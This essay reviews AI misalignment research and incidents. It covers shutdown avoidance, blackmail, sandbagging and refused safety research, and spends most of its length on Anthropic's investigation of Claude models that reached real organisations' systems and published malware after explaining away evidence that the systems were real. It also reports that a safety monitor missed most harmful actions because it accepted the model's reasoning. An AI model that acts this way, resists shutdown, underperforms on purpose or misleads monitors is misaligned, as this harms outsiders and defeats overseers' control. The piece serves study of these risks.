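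To test whether the model knew the user would object to what it was doing, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the workaround that a broad one would reveal. A model with something to hide should have chosen the narrow review more often after going around the check than after fixing all the errors, but the researchers never saw this.

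They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that they could easily be wrong, because the model may have suspected it was being tested, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or been willing to skip work but unwilling to hide it.

Their conclusion depends partly on the post's definition of misalignment, which includes a bad action only if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. Under the broader definition used here, the laziness would also be misalignment if avoiding the repair did harm, because the developers didn't intend it. Training would then have to change the model's willingness to do tedious work, since clearer instructions alone might not help.

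### Alarming behaviour with less alarming causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which researchers looked more closely at worrying behaviour and found a more benign explanation. In one case that looked like self-preservation, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

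That result rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear instruction. It doesn't rule out a weaker drive that affects the model only when its instructions conflict, because the clarification removed the conflict as well as the confusion.

In another case, models that faced deletion could try to prevent it by blackmailing someone. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and when Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Most of the blackmail in this scenario therefore depended on that instruction, but a model that blackmails people in 18% of runs without it still has a serious fault. Other researchers found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on whether it blackmailed anyone. Anthropic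 has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

The third case concerned sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a documentation file warning that if it scored above 50% on arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would erase its knowledge of the subject. It often gave wrong answers on purpose. Singh and colleagues found that it could score higher. When a *low* score had those consequences instead, it scored below 50% in only about 1% of runs.

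R1's reasoning showed that it was confused about what the user wanted. The prompt began by saying that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and a warning said that a high score would prevent deployment, so R1 took the warning as an instruction to do badly. The researchers tried two ways to remove this confusion without telling the model to do its best. In one, they deleted the sentence about deployment, made the file longer and marked the warning as a comment for developers. In the other, they moved the warning into a log of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but the developers hadn't meant the model to see it. R1 largely stopped underperforming in both cases.

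A more obvious edit was to add a sentence explaining that the researchers wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability. With only that edit, R1 still underperformed in 35% of runs, compared with 6% after the more thorough changes. It often acknowledged the new sentence and then found a reason to disregard it. Someone who tried only that edit might have wrongly ruled out confusion as the cause.

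The other seven cases on the list are as follows.

| Model | What looked alarming | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | It made up search results after researchers planted defamatory claims about its developer | It took the claims for an attack hidden in its input, which training had taught it to ignore |
| Claude 4.5 models | They refused some safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI | They may have seen the requests as attempts to get around their safeguards |
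| Claude Mythos Preview | It completed tasks by aggressive methods that users wouldn't endorse | Its drive to finish the task outweighed the risks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | It took undesirable actions in behavioural tests | It often saw the tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
| Gemini models | They took the very action that a test was designed to detect | They had recognised the test and took the action on purpose |
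| Gemini 3 Pro | It used other tools after an instruction to use only one | The permitted tool was broken, and the model complied once its instructions covered that situation |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | It copied answers to practice questions into a prompt that was meant to improve maths ability in general | It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it risked doing this, which suggests poor judgement |

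The list shows that alarming behaviour can have a less alarming cause, but not how often it does, because the cases were chosen to make that point. Some of the explanations also don't excuse much. For example, a drive to finish tasks that outweighs concern about the risks is still a form of recklessness. The explanation for the refusals is tentative and based partly on similar cases in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

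*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal experiments lead researchers to read too much into such behaviour. The same weaknesses can also lead investigators to excuse a model too easily.

### Was o3 confused?

Singh and colleagues also tried their two R1 edits on OpenAI's o3, and its underperformance mostly disappeared too. They wrote that confusion about the instructions fully explained both models' behaviour, although they had said they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought.

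A researcher who worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* had varied the consequences of a high score and found that o3 underperformed when it stood to lose deployment or abilities, but not when the consequences were unrelated to these. A model that merely mistook warnings for instructions should have underperformed in both cases.

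The authors replied that only a warning about deployment conflicted with the sentence about wanting to deploy the model, so only that warning would cause confusion. They proposed removing the sentence and varying the consequences again. The critic had data from such prompts, with 200 runs per version. With many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed when it stood to lose deployment or abilities, and it showed no significant underperformance when the consequences were unrelated. The authors accepted that this answered their objection and said they regretted the wording of their conclusion.

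The two sides still disagreed about how much the original edits had shown. The critic argued that some combination of edits can nearly always make bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. The authors answered that they hadn't searched for one, because they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged. That makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't show that the edits affected only o3's confusion. A model that wanted to be deployed could also be less likely to act on a warning if the file was longer and the warning less prominent.

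The evidence favours the critic's modest claim that a wish to avoid these consequences caused part of o3's underperformance. It doesn't show how large a part, and it doesn't affect the conclusion about R1. The same edits had similar effects on two models that may have had different reasons for underperforming, so an explanation that holds for one model needs to be tested separately on another.

### Which features of a situation matter

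Case studies can't show which causes are common. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces to look for general patterns. Each workplace gave the model a chance to do something "unsanctioned", meaning something that violated norms or people's intentions. For example, a model that sorted a chief executive's messages could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the model.

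The researchers varied 12 features of each situation independently and at random, and collected 628,653 runs. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goal. These included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted, whether the model faced replacement, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to consult humans.

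The analysis assumes that each feature multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a fixed amount. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that goal conflicts and stated goals each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. In 92% of the cases where either had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular workplace, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. The instruction in the blackmail prompt multiplied the odds by about 28, so that prompt is a poor guide to how much a typical feature matters.

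Overall, the strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation in behaviour, and between 30% and 70% in most models. That share depends on which 12 features the researchers chose. More capable models didn't respond more to strategic features as a group, though some evidence suggested that they responded more to goal conflicts.

Even that trend may have an innocent explanation. The effect was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in a scenario where a user asked them to send an urgent email opposing a decision about buying computer chips. When goals conflicted, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the email was urgent, but a careful assistant might also ask when it notices a serious disagreement.

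Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference to what the models did. It should have mattered a great deal if they were calculating how to reach a goal, so this is some evidence that they weren't. However, this feature was often less obvious in the prompts than a threat or a conflict, and the models may not have noticed it.

UK AISI concludes that earlier examples of bad behaviour are partly signs of genuine misalignment in those situations. *Propensity Inference* is more cautious, and its caution seems better justified. A conflict might raise the rate at which a model deletes messages because deletion serves the model's goal, or because a prompt about conflict draws attention to the possibility of deleting things.

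Järviniemi and colleagues also had to avoid mistaking chance for an effect, because their first scenarios produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour and they had to revise them until some appeared. Suppose a researcher writes 100 versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and the model misbehaves 2% of the time in each. If she runs each version 50 times, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will show four or more cases of misbehaviour, a rate of at least 8%. If she picks that version, removes the threat of replacement and runs it again, the rate will probably fall to around 2%. The threat will seem to have caused the difference, although it had no effect.

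To reduce this problem, the researchers tested each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, so they weren't selecting scenarios where a threat happened to coincide with bad behaviour. The scenarios were still designed to bring out such behaviour, and some models recognised that they were being tested, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### How far a test should move a belief

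We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a test result should change our estimate that a model is misaligned. Suppose that 5% of models that behave in some suspicious way are misaligned and the rest are confused. We then give each model a chance to hide what it did. Misaligned models take that chance and fail the test 60% of the time, while confused models fail 20% of the time for innocent reasons.

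Of 1,000 suspicious models, 50 are misaligned and 30 of those fail. The other 950 are confused and 190 of those fail. A model that fails therefore has a 30/220, or about 14%, chance of being misaligned. That is nearly three times the initial 5%, but confusion is still much more likely. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2.6%.

Three tests can change the picture much more if their results are independent for each kind of model.

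| Result of three tests | Probability that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| Fails all three | 59% |
| Fails two | 19% |
| Fails one | 4% |
| Passes all three | 0.7% |

The tests are not independent if something affects all of them. Suppose a misaligned model has a 50% chance of suspecting that it is under investigation. If it does, it behaves exactly like a confused model in all three tests. Otherwise, it fails all three. It still fails each test 60% of the time on average. But passing all three now lowers the probability of misalignment only to 2.6%, the same as passing one, because the two extra tests can't reveal a model that suspects an investigation. This is why *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends tests that don't share the same weaknesses, and advises investigators to change their minds very little when a predicted sign of misalignment fails to appear. The absence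 of the sign would be stronger evidence if the same test had already caught a model known to be hiding something.

The starting probability matters just as much. If half of the suspicious models were misaligned, a single failure would raise the probability of misalignment to 75%. Someone who has seen many false alarms and someone who expects deception can therefore interpret the same result correctly and still disagree about the model.

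Nobody knows the real failure rates for such tests, and measuring them requires models whose motives are already known. The post describes one attempt to create a pair of such models. Both must repay a friend named Thompson. One has secret instructions to send the money to an account named "Thompsom" instead. The other does the task honestly, and the researchers then change every "Thompson" in its record to "Thompsom", so that it appears to have paid the wrong account by mistake. A good investigation should incriminate the first model and clear the second. Testing many pairs would give measured rates to replace the 60% and 20%, at least for the kinds of deception that researchers know how to create.

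## Evidence from real incidents and systems in use

Investigators of a real incident work from a record of what happened, sometimes of a single run, and don't have a pair of models with known motives to compare. In 2026, Anthropic reached two different verdicts on the same three incidents within six weeks, mainly because it stopped relying on what its models had written about their own beliefs.

### The first verdict

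Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret hidden on another machine. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models reached the open internet and got into the systems of real organisations. The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed.

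Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The models kept describing what they found as part of a simulation, which is what their instructions implied. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target wasn't clear evidence of a problem. On this account, the models made a mistake, and the remedy was to close the connection. Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

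Some facts in the July account do not fit this verdict well. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then dismissed the worry, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

### What changed the verdict

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It now found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

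It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. (Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new software to check it.) The researchers first tested whether the model could have recognized that it was dealing with real systems. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as simulated in 72% and had not addressed whether it was real in the rest.

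This comparison is imperfect because the fresh copies saw none of the earlier context, whereas the original model's prompt described a simulation and so gave it good reason to expect one. But enough evidence should still overturn a strong expectation. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, it should think the internet is more likely real than not. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never held that conclusion for long.

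The model's stated beliefs also became less accurate as the run went on. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. By its 250th action it did so in about 15%, and when it published the software, in close to none. Its answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, versus 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

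The most informative test was to change the evidence and rerun the model. If ignorance had caused the harm, better evidence should have reduced it. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs. Stronger signs that the target was real raised this to about 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

When one added line stated that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it wasn't indifferent to undeniable harm, but the mere possibility of harm didn't stop it, which is close to the legal meaning of recklessness.

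Momentum also made the model harder to stop. A reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns came in between.

Evidence from the model's internal activity was weaker. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in ordinary language. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the tool's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. In other cases, the descriptions mentioned "building a justification", which could mean that the model was rationalising or just that it was writing an argument. The descriptions can also contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

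### Three models with different false beliefs

The three models that Anthropic studied in depth had different excuses, and different information stopped them.

| Model | What it said about its target | What had little or no effect | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Strong signs that it was real | A plain statement that it was real |
| Internal research model | It was part of a replica of the internet | Seeing a real company's name, in most reruns | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
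| Opus 4.7 | It was real but part of the exercise | More evidence that it was real | A note from the operator forbidding access |

The internal research model took more care than Mythos 5. It ran experiments to test whether the internet was real but drew the wrong conclusion. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of its observations to be signs of a real system, while the model itself had interpreted only 31% that way. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias whenever the researchers asked.

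The result that had encouraged Anthropic in July turned out to be partly luck. When the researchers reran this model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. But when its instructions offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model took that option in every rerun, within four turns of finding its original target gone.

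Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it had permission to enter the company's system. When asked, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to enter the system 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always acknowledged that nobody had. Evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model already accepted this. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

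Anthropic has examined the fourth incident less closely and is less concerned about it. The model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but another misconfiguration prevented it from ending the run. It then got into a third party's system, which it thought was part of the exercise.

### A false belief that suits the task

These cases are hard to classify. A model that believes its target is simulated does harm unknowingly, so its action looks like a mistake. But if it holds that belief because the belief lets it finish the task, the harm comes from a disposition its developers didn't intend, which is misalignment. The model may still be sincere, like the AI trader that believes its fraud is legitimate, except that the trader's belief came from training and Mythos 5 formed its belief during the task.

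In a second incident, in July 2026, Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test exercise UK AISI was running. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether this person was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. Mythos 5 pointed out in 90% of its answers that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Models also argued circularly that the person must be part of the exercise, because it had to be solvable and targeting the person seemed to be the only way to solve it.

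Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. But an honest reasoner who expected a simulation might also make errors that mostly favoured that conclusion. A sharper test would use an exercise that the model could complete only if it concluded that its surroundings were real. If its errors then favoured reality, the motive to complete the task would be the likely cause. If they still favoured simulation, its expectations would be more likely.

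The same investigation suggests that the attack may not have depended on the false belief. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every simulated run. Even when the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. The model could state the relevant facts but didn't act on them, possibly because its alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

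Self-serving beliefs can also mislead anyone who relies on a model's reasoning to detect misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the first incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Investigators therefore need to review suspicious runs both with and without the chain of thought.

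If the fault is in how the model weighs evidence, better information will help only when it leaves no room for doubt. Training seems to help more. Anthropic sometimes trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. A later experiment scored bias from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The average was about 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for a version that had received more of this training.

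Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. At the time, its tests had shown only a small decline in alignment, within the normal variation between training runs. The decision was clearly a mistake in hindsight, but less clearly one given what Anthropic knew.

### How often other models do the same

Anthropic tested whether newer models share the fault by building simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. UK AISI built 100 scenarios of its own. The two organisations counted different things, as the table shows.

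| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models here, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But the older Opus 4.7 had a rate of 22% on Anthropic's test, lower than either of the two, so these results don't show steady improvement, and Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier.

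Anthropic warns against taking its rates literally. The program that ran the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give models impossible tasks with unclear limits. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. That makes the behaviour less worrying if the simulation was recognisably fake, but a model that can't reliably tell simulations from real systems shouldn't take harmful actions because it guesses that it's in a simulation.

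UK AISI's much lower rates have the opposite problem. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while newer Claude models suspected this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

### Missing denominators and interested investigators

Any estimate from these incidents of how often models behave this way in real use depends almost entirely on which runs one counts. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during UK AISI's tests, where internet access was deliberately left on.

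| Runs with unsanctioned actions | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 1 in 69 million |
| 6 | 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9 | 43 runs of Mythos 5 at UK AISI | About 1 in 5 |

The first two rates are low mainly because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity. A useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which a model was stuck, could reach real systems and had some reason to think they weren't real, but Anthropic hasn't published that number. The third rate comes closer, but it covers one model on a few difficult tasks. Across all the models in the affected tests, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

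The sample is also selected. A search for serious incidents won't reveal how often a model reasoned just as badly but happened to harm nobody. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments from the same partner, and so treats them as a problem with the supply of tests rather than four independent model failures. The shared misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why fresh copies of Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the original explained away.

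Anthropic also investigated its own models, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. To its credit, it replaced a favourable conclusion with a harsher one, but outsiders had little means of correcting the first conclusion themselves. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

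METR's other recent work on Anthropic shows how the terms of access can limit such a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

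Even full access to the transcripts may not be enough. METR also investigated OpenAI's July incident, in which about 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so anyone who took them all at face value would have been misled.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine companies that break the rules. An expert quoted by Scientific American is wary of passing new laws after every incident, but argues that people must answer for what agents do because people create them and give them their tasks. A regulator who takes this view can hold a company responsible without first deciding whether its model was mistaken or misaligned.

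### Why a good average doesn't settle whether driverless cars are acceptable

Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, complain that dozens of benchmarks measure how well models write code or pass exams, but none measures whether an agent does what its user meant. Driverless cars come closer to having such a measure, because their makers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

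Self-driving cars may not be acceptable everywhere, even if their average safety record is very good. Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall. Several of its cars then drive into a construction closure on a freeway, and another goes around a police roadblock. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator bars the fleet from freeways.

The good average and the ban are compatible, because an average can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Over 100 million miles, they would have 100 crashes and the driverless fleet would have 20. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and that the driverless cars are 20 times as likely as people to crash there. We would expect the fleet to have only 0.2 crashes in the 10,000 miles that pass closures, so doubling the danger there would hardly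 change its total.

Injury rates also leave out some of what the public expects of a driver. A car that drives around a police roadblock without hitting anyone adds no injuries to the count, but the police need to know that cars will stop for them. If one car responds wrongly to a roadblock, the whole fleet may have the same fault, as copies of an agent may.

The argument against the ban is that it may itself cause injuries. If the cars are also 80% safer on freeways, then under the same assumptions every million miles that passengers switch to human drivers will lead to 0.8 more injury crashes. Weighing those crashes against the risk from the fault requires a separate crash rate for freeways and an estimate of how often the cars meet closures and roadblocks there, neither of which the overall average provides.

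Comparing AI agents with people would leave the same gap. A coding agent might lose far fewer folders than human administrators do and still have Mythos 5's fault, because that fault appears mainly when the agent can't complete its task by permitted means. Evaluators would have to create such situations deliberately and report the results separately from the average.
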